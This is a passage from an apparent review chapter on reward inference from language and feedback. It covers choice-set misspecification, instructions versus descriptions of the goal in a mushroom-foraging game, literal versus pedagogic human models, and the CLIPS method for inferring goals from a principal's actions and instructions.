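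*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares a speaker who chooses utterances to inform the listener with one who chooses them to maximise the listener's expected reward. The difference is easy to miss because, in the classic test of such models, one object is right and all the others are equally wrong, so both goals favour the same utterances. The two speakers behaved identically in a simulation of that test. The paper also introduces a game in which every object has some value and the speaker sends one message about what a feature is worth, such as "circles are worth 2". There, the informative speaker was always truthful, and her listener earned 0.54 on average. The reward-maximising speaker was truthful only 36% of the time, and her listener earned 1.28. She exaggerated to steer the listener towards good objects, but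 did so less when she had to plan for choices beyond the current one.

### Combining instructions with other feedback

When a robot has several pieces of feedback $c_1, \dots, c_n$, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i)$$

Each piece of evidence can have its own choice set, grounding and $\beta$. Suppose the robot hears "do not go into the water" and starts to walk round, and the principal immediately presses the off switch. If she wanted the dry goal, she has swapped a trajectory worth 2 for one worth 0, and the probability that she does this is 0.12. If she wanted stillness, the probability that she presses the switch is 0.88. Multiplying these by 0.58 and 0.26 gives 0.07 and 0.23, so the posterior for the dry goal drops from 0.69 to 0.23.

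This also determines how much weight each kind of feedback should get, which designers otherwise have to tune by hand. *MAVRL* (2026) applies the idea at a larger scale using approximate Bayesian inference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of feedback together narrow down the reward further than either alone if each can resolve some ambiguity that the other can't. In a single environment, though, most sources leave much the same ambiguity, so feedback from several environments may help more.

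Multiplying likelihoods can also go wrong if the model of how people speak or act is mistaken, because two sources may then strongly support different rewards. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that the robot should then consider a broader set of possible rewards. This makes the robot more cautious, but it loses some of the information either source could have provided.

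The formula assumes *conditional independence*: for a given reward function, knowing one piece of feedback doesn't help to predict the others. That is reasonable if the robot asks for a demonstration today and a comparison tomorrow. It fails if the principal can speak, push the robot's arm or switch it off, and picks one of these herself. Her choice of method is then evidence too, which Jeon and colleagues call *meta-choice*. They model it in two steps. She first picks a type of feedback $C_i$ by the noisily rational rule, according to the reward she expects from using it, then picks an option within that type:

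$$P(c \mid r) = P(C_i \mid r)\,P(c \mid r, C_i)$$

The first step has its own rationality parameter, $\beta_0$. In a simulation, a robot crosses a grid with lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction goes through lava, so the person switches the robot off. A robot that considers the unused corrections becomes more confident that lava is bad than one that considers only the switch. In another layout, the person corrects the path, and the unused switch is evidence that reaching the goal matters to them.

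But people may shout at a robot only because their hands are full. When the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot learned badly. When the person was at least moderately deliberate, a wrong value of $\beta_0$ made little difference. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the choice of feedback type when a person seems to make it poorly. They also suggest adding the person's effort to the model, which would account for cases where someone shouts because their hands are full.

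### Guessing what else the principal could have said

Small changes to the choice set can reverse the result. Without "stay where you are" in the water example, the posterior for the dry goal would have been 0.45 instead of 0.69, and the robot would have stood still. With that option kept and "go to the goal and keep dry" added, the posterior would have been 0.49, and the robot would again have stood still, though only just, because a principal who wanted it to reach the goal dry would probably have used the clearer sentence. The sensible reading depends on the list having a short way to ask the robot to stay still and no short way to ask for a dry trip to the goal.

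Goodman and Stuhlmüller did not need to explain where the alternatives come from, because "none", "some" and "all" are a standard set, but instructions seldom have a standard set of alternatives.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They then measured the damage from different errors in four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, while the robot assumed a different set. They compared the resulting behaviour with that of a robot that knew the right set, and called the lost reward *regret*:

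| Where the best route is | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller than the person's | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger than the person's | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Partly overlaps the person's | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger than the person's | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly overlaps the person's | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7.

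Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes. In one case, the person could show only two bad routes, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several others that were shorter and had less lava, but not the route she had rejected. The robot concluded that she liked lava and long walks, when she wanted to avoid both. A principal who can't think of the right word and settles for a poor one could cause a similar mistake.

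The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would make the same choice from either set. When each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version, the average regret is zero. A designer who always errs in the same direction doesn't meet that condition, so the average regret need not be zero.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, advise the opposite. In their example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee upright controls the joystick so poorly that even their best attempt spills most of it. If the robot assumes they could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, but if it compares their attempt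 only with clumsier ones, it can infer that they were trying to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the choice set can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. They tested a robot that generates its own list of alternatives by making the person's joystick movements noisier, simpler or more constant. Ten students each taught a real robot arm three tasks that they couldn't demonstrate properly. The robot learned what the students wanted more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything.

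Much of the disagreement is about whether the person could have chosen the best option. Freedman and colleagues' case for a large set rests partly on a small gain when she could, but their results also show a loss when she couldn't, as in the coffee problem. Fluent speakers are more like people who could, since they can usually say what they want if they make the effort. But both papers studied demonstrations, so neither settles the question for language. The guarantee for small sets also depends on perfect rationality. Without "stay where you are" in the set, a robot that assumed a perfectly rational principal would learn nothing from the water sentence, as the proof shows. A robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ would move slightly towards the wrong answer.

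Paraphrases cause a different problem, because they change the posterior without giving the principal any new meanings to choose from. Adding "don't move" and "stay put" to the original three sentences raises the posterior for the dry goal from 0.69 to 0.79. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) found that people don't treat similar options as fully separate choices. Given one good route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, 47.5% of people went left. In another group, who had one route on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left, although the noisily rational rule predicted only 23%. The paper's alternative rule, which gives less weight to options that resemble each other, predicted 47.5%.

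For sentences, this suggests counting meanings instead of wordings. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, used language models to estimate how strongly a context leads people to expect a stronger word, such as "all" in place of "some". The more expected the stronger word was, the more often people took its absence to mean that it didn't apply. Across different pairs of words, this held reliably only when the researchers treated alternatives as meanings. A model of likely speech can also supply the alternatives. The system in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) samples them from a neural network trained to describe scenes, since nobody could list every possible description.

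A designer can avoid guessing which instructions a person is choosing from by offering a fixed menu, but *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that people may feel they lack control if the menu is too short. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot could check with the person whether it has assumed the right set of options. If she does something outside that set, they want the robot to fall back on a safe default.

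The robot can also keep several possible choice sets in mind. Economists do this when they study purchases: *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) treats the options that each buyer considered as unknown and different from person to person. Applied to instructions, this means averaging the likelihood over the possible lists:

$$P(u \mid r) = \sum_{C} P(C)\,P(u \mid r, C)$$

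If the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the principal having thought of "go to the goal and keep dry", its posterior for the dry goal is 0.62, and it walks around the water. The designer still has to choose the lists and their probabilities, but a mistake in any one list now does less harm.

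## Instructions compared with descriptions of the goal

The three utterances available to the principal beside the water were all instructions. She could instead have given a *description*, which tells the robot something about her reward function, such as "getting wet is very bad". A description names no action, so it may help less immediately, but the robot can still use it later beside a different pond. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) work out when a helpful person should use each kind of utterance, and what an assistant can learn from that choice.

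Their setting is a foraging trip. Mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, which makes nine kinds. Every feature has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its two:

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A guide knows these values and a tourist doesn't, so the guide plays the principal and the tourist plays the assistant. The tourist comes to a patch with three different kinds of mushroom and picks one. This setup is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the options change from round to round, each choice gives an immediate reward, and no choice affects which options come next. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Milli and colleagues' model of orders.

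The guide may give either one instruction or one description. An instruction names one of the nine kinds of mushroom, as in "take the spotted red mushroom". A literal tourist takes that mushroom if the patch contains it and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a *partial policy* because a policy is a rule for acting in every situation, and an instruction covers only some patches. A description gives a value to one feature, as in "green is +2". A literal tourist accepts the value, learns nothing about the other features, and chooses by the noisily rational rule with $\beta = 3$. The guide can give any of the six features any whole-number value from −2 to +2, so she has 30 possible descriptions, of which only six are true.

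These rules determine how useful each utterance will be later. "Take the spotted green mushroom" names the best kind, but only a third of later patches contain it. In the rest, the tourist picks at random, and so earns an average of 0.75 per patch across all later patches. "Green is +2" helps in the 76% of patches that contain something green, and with it the tourist earns an average of 1.28.

### How far ahead the speaker is planning

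The *horizon* $H$ is the number of choices the tourist will make on the strength of one utterance. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. Sumers and colleagues give her this utility:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the guide expects from a literal tourist's pick in the first patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average of that reward over all 84 possible patches. The horizon $H$ measures the tourist's autonomy. At $H = 1$, the guide supervises closely and can speak again at the next patch. As $H$ grows, the tourist forages with less supervision.

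In this invented example, an instruction is worth 2 now and 0.3 per patch later, and a description is worth 1.4 now and 1.0 per patch later. The last column gives the chance that a guide with $\beta = 3$ picks the description if these are her only options.

| H | Instruction | Description | Chance of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
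| 10 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.85 |

The instruction is better than the description at $H = 1$ and worse from $H = 2$ onward. The two are equal when $0.3 + 1.7/H = 1.0 + 0.4/H$, which gives a horizon of about 1.86. At $H = 2$ the description is only slightly better, so a noisily rational guide would still give the instruction 46% of the time.

Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect guide ($\beta = 10$) at a patch with no green mushrooms, where the spotted red one was the best. At short horizons, the guide steered the tourist towards that mushroom, using either an instruction or a description. At medium horizons, she warned that blue is bad, which helped at this patch and at others. At long horizons, she said that green is good, which was the most useful fact about the other patches but didn't help at this one.

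Instructions become more useful relative to descriptions when there are more actions to choose from. In a patch of three mushrooms, describing a single feature often identifies the best one as reliably as naming it in full. In a patch with all nine kinds, "take the spotted green mushroom" would earn 3, while "green is +2" would leave the tourist choosing among three green ones for an average of about 2. In the simulations, larger patches made guides more inclined to give instructions. Having only nine kinds of mushroom exaggerates this effect somewhat, because a larger patch is also more likely to contain the named mushroom again. A household robot may not get that benefit, because having more possible actions today doesn't make yesterday's order more likely to apply.

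### An utterance as a stand-in for the reward

In the companion paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers and colleagues compare the guide to an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. This function is a *proxy* that has to produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind, but doesn't have to state what she really values. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward. It infers which rewards would have made the proxy a good choice for that environment, and stays uncertain about what the proxy leaves open.

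A sentence can be a proxy in the same way. Suppose a patch has three mushrooms, and the only spotted one is the best. If the guide truthfully says "spotted is +1", a literal tourist picks the spotted mushroom 91% of the time. If she says "spotted is +2", the tourist picks it 99.5% of the time. The false sentence works better here, but a tourist who believes it will overvalue spots from then on.

The tourist's problem differs from inverse reward design because the robot knows which environment the engineer was writing for, whereas the tourist can't see how many patches the guide had in mind. If he knew this number, $H$, he could invert her choice rule directly and the two problems would be the same. Language also has advantages over a numerical proxy because people find it easier to produce and it can refer to things that aren't present, such as a poisonous mushroom the tourist hasn't encountered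 yet.

A wrong guess about the guide's horizon can lower the tourist's reward. Suppose the patch holds a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom, and the guide says "take the spotted red mushroom". The tourist knows every value except whether green is worth 2 and red 0, which is the truth, or the reverse. He thinks both are equally likely, and he assumes for now that guides can only give instructions. If he also assumes $H = 1$, his probability that red is the valuable colour stays at 0.50, since the spotted red mushroom is the best of these three in either case. If he assumes $H = 4$, it rises to 0.67, because a guide who was planning ahead and liked green might well have named a green mushroom that isn't in this patch. He will then prefer red to green at the next patch, which will lower his reward.

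The companion paper's simulations show the same failure. When the guide was thinking only of the first patch and the tourist assumed a longer horizon, he did worse than a literal tourist, who at least drew no false conclusions. Sumers and colleagues' remedy is to treat the horizon as one more unknown and add up over its possible values:

$$P(\theta \mid u) \propto \sum_{H} P(u \mid \theta, H)\,P(H)\,P(\theta)$$

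They call this the *latent-horizon* listener. It uses the form of the utterance as evidence about $H$. In the invented example with the table, suppose $H = 1$ and $H = 4$ are equally likely beforehand. Hearing the instruction raises the probability of $H = 1$ to 0.78, and hearing the description lowers it to 0.16. The listener therefore applies an instruction mainly to the situation in which it was given and a description more widely, although nobody programmed that rule. The full version performs this calculation for every possible reward function at once.

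The model needs both instructions and descriptions in its choice set. If the tourist who assumed $H = 4$ allows that the guide could also have said "red is +2" or "green is +2", his probability for red drops from 0.67 to 0.51, because a guide who was planning ahead and valued red would probably have said so outright. A listener can also learn from what a description omits. After "green is +2", the latent-horizon listener thinks it less likely that any texture is worth as much as +2 or as little as −2, since the guide would have had reason to mention that instead.

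### What people said to tourists

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. The guide saw the tourist's first patch and knew whether zero, one or three unseen patches would follow, so the horizons were 1, 2 and 4. Guides built their advice from drop-down menus. The researchers cut the number of possible descriptions from 30 to 16, by removing the features worth nothing and the value zero, to make the effort of giving instructions and descriptions more equal. Guides never learned how their tourists did, so they could not learn by trial and error which kind of advice worked better.

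As the model predicts, people mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and mostly gave descriptions when there was more than one. Individuals varied a good deal. Three people gave only instructions, three gave only descriptions, and the other 93 used both.

Sumers and colleagues then gave these utterances to simulated tourists who interpreted them in different ways, and calculated what each would earn on average in a later patch. Random picking earns 0 and perfect picking earns 1.75. They also let the tourists keep learning from their own finds over 25 picks, and measured each tourist's regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by always picking the best mushroom available.

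| How the tourist interprets the advice | Reward per later patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did better on both measures than listeners using either of the two fixed assumptions. It also earned slightly more per patch than the listener that knew the true horizon, which shouldn't happen if people follow the model exactly. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people departed from it, because someone advising a tourist with four patches may still speak as if there were one, and a listener who infers the horizon can allow for that. But the gap is only 0.01, and the listener that knew the horizon did better on regret, so a listener loses little by not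 being told the horizon.

The researchers chose $\beta = 3$ for the listeners because it gave the best results on these same utterances, which makes the listeners look slightly better than they should. However, the latent-horizon listener earned at least 0.85 at every whole-number $\beta$ from 1 to 10, still more than the literal one.

Nearly all of the latent-horizon listener's advantage comes from instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, it earned 0.42 more per patch than the literal listener, who gets nothing from an instruction once the named mushroom is out of sight. About 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind, such as solid green. This also hurts the literal listener in the long run, because he keeps taking the named mushroom whenever he sees it, even after his own experience suggests that spotted green is better. On the 1,569 descriptions, the latent-horizon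 listener earned 0.07 less than the literal listener.

### Why people's descriptions were mostly true

The loss on descriptions comes from wrongly expecting guides to exaggerate. The guide in the model will exaggerate if that gets the tourist a better pick, but real guides almost always gave the true value. A listener who expects exaggeration hears "spotted is +1" and still thinks +2 quite plausible, and so loses information that a literal tourist keeps. Based on the two averages, a listener who reasoned about instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the experiment.

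A longer planning horizon makes a reward-maximising speaker more truthful, but does not guarantee honesty. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, this speaker's share of true messages rose from 36% to 53% when she planned for all nine objects at once instead of three. A perfectly rational speaker planning for all nine always told the truth, because exaggerating one feature to improve one choice makes others worse. Her honesty also depended on the limited set of messages. The most useful one available was "green is worth 2", and she could not name a higher number. In the model, "green is worth 5" would have steered the listener slightly better.

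So the horizon alone is unlikely to explain why people are so truthful. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with a game that separates true utterances from useful ones. People cared about both, and when the two conflicted they traded one against the other by degrees instead of always putting one first. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write this trade-off as a single utility:

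$$U(u) = \lambda\,U_{\text{helpful}}(u) + (1 - \lambda)\,U_{\text{honest}}(u)$$

$U_{\text{helpful}}$ is the reward the listener earns, and $U_{\text{honest}}$ is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. In the patch with the spotted red, solid blue and striped blue mushrooms, the tourist earns 0.68 after hearing the true "spotted is +1" and 0.98 after hearing the false "spotted is +2". The lie raises helpfulness by 0.30 but lowers honesty by 2, so the guide prefers the truth unless $\lambda$ is above 0.87. A modest concern for honesty is therefore enough to deter most small exaggerations. A listener who knew this could rely more on the literal content of descriptions, but not treat them as certain, because the guide might still lie if doing so raised the listener's reward enough.

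### Whether the person is teaching at all

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, raise a more basic doubt about listeners of this kind. They distinguish a *literal* person, who simply pursues her objective, from a *pedagogic* one, who acts to show a robot what the objective is. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that this is allowed.

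Now she keeps to the pavement. With equal priors, a literal robot gives "grass is forbidden" a probability of 0.67, and a pedagogic robot gives it a probability of 1. The pedagogic robot infers far too much from her route if she was just going for a walk, while the literal robot infers too little if she was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic robot's mistake is the worse one, in the sense that the team never does better by it. Write $U(\text{person}, \text{robot})$ for the reward they share:

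$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \geq U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \geq U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \geq U(\text{lit}, \text{ped})$$

The first inequality holds because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person has adapted her behaviour to suit a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The third holds because a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person. The second and fourth terms are the mismatched pairs, so wrongly assuming that a person is literal is never worse than wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic.

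They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had walked through small grid worlds with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Even with these teachers, the literal robot guessed the dangerous colours slightly more accurately than the pedagogic one, although the difference was within the margin of error. Part of the reason is that 30% of the teachers behaved more like the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

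Improving the model of people didn't fix the problem. A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than either alone, but a robot that used the blend was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two possible objectives and three possible signals, one of them ambiguous. One model of the person gives the observed signals four times the probability that a rival model does, mainly because it is right about how often she sends a signal that only one objective could produce. That accuracy doesn't help inference, because the signal identifies the objective under either model. The rival is closer to the truth about which objective the ambiguous signal favours, so it assigns the true objectives a higher probability overall, 0.15 compared with 0.13.

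Inferring the horizon answers part of this objection. Someone who says "take the red one" is speaking to be understood, whereas someone walking along a pavement may not have the robot in mind. The main uncertainty with language is how widely the speaker means the instruction to apply, which the horizon represents. In the mushroom experiment, cautiously assuming $H = 1$ earned less (0.83) than assuming $H = 4$ (0.91). This result depends on the mix of tourists, about two-thirds of whom had more than one patch to visit. In the companion paper's simulations, the cautious assumption did better when all the guides were thinking of a single patch.

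The comparison with the literal tourist is a weaker answer to Milli and Dragan than it seems, because their literal robot infers a reward function from what it sees, while the literal tourist infers nothing from an instruction. He is therefore much easier to outperform, and the tourist who assumes $H = 1$ is a closer match for their robot. Every version of the guide also chooses her words for a literal tourist and cares only about his reward. The latent-horizon listener is unsure how far ahead she is looking but never doubts that she does both of these things, and Milli and Dragan would have predicted the loss on descriptions from that.

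Their theorem ranks the two mistakes without saying how large each one is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case in which the literal assumption is costly. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and two are already stacked. She places the third and the robot places the last. Shape A requires her to put a block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, so she can start with either. Suppose that she puts hers at the side. Someone who wanted B would do that half the time, so if the robot's prior for A is $b$, a literal robot arrives at

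$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a prior of 0.3 for A, the probability of A comes to 0.46, and the robot finishes shape B. The formula already assumes that she never makes mistakes, so trusting her more wouldn't help. Whenever the prior for A is below a third, no move she makes will get her shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. Their pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that move fits only B, so it takes a block at the side to mean A.

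If the prior of 0.3 is accurate, the four pairings finish the right shape this often:

| | She chooses her move as a signal | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 65% |

The results match Milli and Dragan's ranking, with the pragmatic robot doing worst when paired with a person who isn't signalling. But it loses only five points by misreading her, whereas the literal robot loses thirty when the person is signalling. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average if more than one person in seven chooses her move as a signal. In another task the literal robot could do better, so a designer needs an estimate of how people actually behave as well as the theorem.

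### Beyond one sentence and one choice

Each tourist in the game hears a single utterance, but a person who works with an assistant for a month says thousands, so the assistant can learn what kind of speaker she is. Bila and colleagues test this with their block-building game, in which each speaker gives 20 instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. Filling in Literal Lisa's gaps from context loses 3.3 points on average, while asking her first earns 5. With the other speaker, Pragmatic Pia, the guess is always right, so asking only loses points. Three language models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) reported less confidence when following Lisa's incomplete instructions than Pia's, but didn't use this difference to decide when to ask. Some asked both speakers too many questions, and others kept guessing. The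 sum over horizons avoids this gap between belief and action, because the listener's beliefs about the speaker enter directly into the rewards it acts on.

In the game, the guide and tourist also agree on what words mean, such as what counts as spotted, and the menus allow only one feature and one number at a time. The model can't interpret "The brownish ones are a bit dodgy" without a way to map "brownish" to a feature and "a bit dodgy" to a value. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a listener could also keep probabilities over meanings, or learn them from experience.

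Picking a mushroom takes one step and doesn't affect the next patch, so the guide can find the value of an utterance by averaging over a table of nine numbers. In the puzzle with the gems, the red key is valuable only because of the door it opens and what is behind that door. To work out why a speaker asked for the key, the listener needs a model of how the speaker plans. A guide in that puzzle could also say useful things that are neither instructions nor facts about reward, such as "red keys open red doors".

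## Inferring a goal from actions and instructions together

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approach the gem puzzle by modelling how the principal plans. Their method, *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search* (CLIPS), assumes that the principal has a plan for both herself and the assistant. She carries out her half of the plan and mentions parts of the plan in her instructions, so her actions and instructions are both evidence about the same hidden plan, and through it, about her goal.

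In the gem puzzle, each key opens one door and then disappears. The robot assistant can carry keys and open doors, but only the principal can pick up a gem. She wants one of four gems, so the assistant has four goals to consider.

### A principal who plans for two

CLIPS begins with a model of how the principal's behaviour arises. She has a goal $g$, and all four gems are equally likely at first. She then works out a joint policy $\pi_g$, which gives a probability to each pair of actions that she and the assistant could take in any situation $s$:

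$$\pi_g(a^h, a^r \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(-\beta\,\hat{Q}_g(s, a^h, a^r)\right)}{\sum_{\tilde{a}^h, \tilde{a}^r}\exp\left(-\beta\,\hat{Q}_g(s, \tilde{a}^h, \tilde{a}^r)\right)}$$

Here $a^h$ is the human principal's action, $a^r$ is the robot's, and $\hat{Q}_g$ is the estimated total cost of reaching the gem if they start with those two actions. This is the noisily rational rule again, with a minus sign because it uses costs instead of rewards.

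Computing each of these costs means solving a planning problem, and solving all of them in advance would take far too long. CLIPS searches for plans only around the current situation and reuses the results of earlier searches. It also has the two parties take turns, which leaves fewer combinations to search.

The joint policy replaces a much harder calculation, in which a fully strategic principal chooses her words by predicting what the robot will infer from them, while the robot reasons about why she chose them, and so on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this is generally intractable and doubt that people are so strategic, citing Milli and Dragan's work on literal and pedagogic humans. They instead borrow an idea from cognitive science. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) describes partners who each imagine a single "we" with its own beliefs,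 desires and intentions, and act as part of it. The paper calls this an Imagined We because no such mind exists, and the partners' versions of it can differ.

Taken literally, the assumption that both partners share one mind implies that the principal has no reason to tell the robot the plan. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) raise this problem themselves in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, the precursor of CLIPS. They defend the model as an approximation that takes little computation because it avoids tracking what each partner believes about the other.

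A principal might also want the robot to do more than its efficient share of the work. In the gem puzzle, CLIPS allows for this by considering four possible sets of action costs. In all four, picking up a key costs the principal 5 and the robot 1. In two, most of her other actions cost double, and in two, unlocking a door is expensive for the robot. The assistant keeps probabilities over these sets as well as over the gems, so it can make sense of a request to fetch a key that she could easily have fetched herself. As the task proceeds, it also learns how reliable she is, represented by $\beta$, from 33 possible values between 1/8 and 32, so the designer doesn't have to guess.

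### From a plan to a sentence

On each turn, the modelled principal speaks with a fixed probability. If she does, CLIPS produces her sentence in three stages:

1. It runs the joint policy forward for some number of steps and keeps only the *salient* actions, meaning those worth mentioning. In the gem puzzle these are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door. Ordinary movement doesn't count.
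2. It picks a random few of these actions, at most three, and turns them into a *command*. This is a formal phrase in which a description replaces the name of each object. "The robot hands me Key 2" becomes "the robot hands me a key that is red".
3. A language model turns the command into English. Its prompt contains 18 examples of commands paired with sentences, such as a command to hand over a blue key paired with "Hand me the blue key."

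The assistant hears only the sentence, so it has to add up over all the commands that could have led to it:

$$P(u \mid s, \pi_g) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid s, \pi_g)$$

The policy supplies $P(c \mid s, \pi_g)$, and the language model supplies $P(u \mid c)$, the probability that someone would word a given command in a given way. The designers therefore don't have to list every possible sentence. The language model plays no part in choosing goals or actions. For the gem puzzle, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used curie, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly.

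The second stage removes the names of objects, which keeps the ambiguity of ordinary speech. If both keys are red, a plan that uses Key 1 and a plan that uses Key 2 lead to the same command. The request for "the red key" therefore can't favour either key by itself, and the assistant has to infer which one is meant from the goal.

### Updating on steps and words

The assistant starts with equal weights on the goals. After each turn, it applies Bayes' rule to both what the principal said and what she did. Over all turns $t$ so far, this gives

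$$P(g \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)\,P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$$

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the update can resolve the request for a red key when three red keys are in view. Suppose that, of the four gems, only the yellow and red ones are behind red doors. The principal has been walking in a direction that fits heading for either the yellow gem or the blue one.

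| Gem | Probability of her words | Probability of her steps | Posterior from words | Posterior from steps | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Red | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Blue | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The instruction alone leaves two gems equally likely, as do the principal's steps alone, but only the yellow gem fits both. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version of the puzzle, CLIPS also infers that the principal wants the yellow gem. The robot then fetches Key 2, because the efficient plan for getting that gem uses it.

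In another case, the principal asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both. It models the principal as mentioning a random selection of her planned actions, so a request for one key doesn't rule out a plan that needs two. Suppose someone who needs two keys mentions only one of them half the time, while someone who wants the yellow gem needs only one key and always asks for it. The request alone then favours the yellow gem by two to one. If her steps so far are four times as likely for someone heading to the red gem, the combined evidence favours red by two to one. The plan for the red gem includes the second key, so CLIPS brings that one too.

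An instruction can also mention what the principal is about to do herself. In one puzzle, she asks the robot to unlock a blue door and adds that she is getting a red key. CLIPS works out which blue door would let her use that key on the next door along. In the household problems, set in a simulator called VirtualHome, an instruction can leave out a quantity. The principal puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The table settings on the assistant's list have one fork and one knife for each plate, so it brings three of each.

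### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

The update uses the principal's actions and leaves out the robot's. In the 2023 precursor, Ying and colleagues included both, because the observer in their model stands outside the team. It watches a principal and a robot who both follow the joint plan, and tries to infer what they are after:

$$P(g \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{t} P(a^h_t \mid \pi_g)\,P(a^r_t \mid \pi_g)$$

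In one of their examples, the principal can reach the green gem without help. The other three gems, and the robot, are behind a red door and a blue door. The red gem is nearer the red door, while the yellow and blue gems are nearer the blue one. She says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Both the model and the people who saw the film favoured the yellow and blue gems, since she would need no help with the green gem and would want the red door open for the red one. People who saw the film without the instruction still thought she might want the green gem after the robot picked up the blue key. Their judgements matched those of the others only when the robot unlocked the door.

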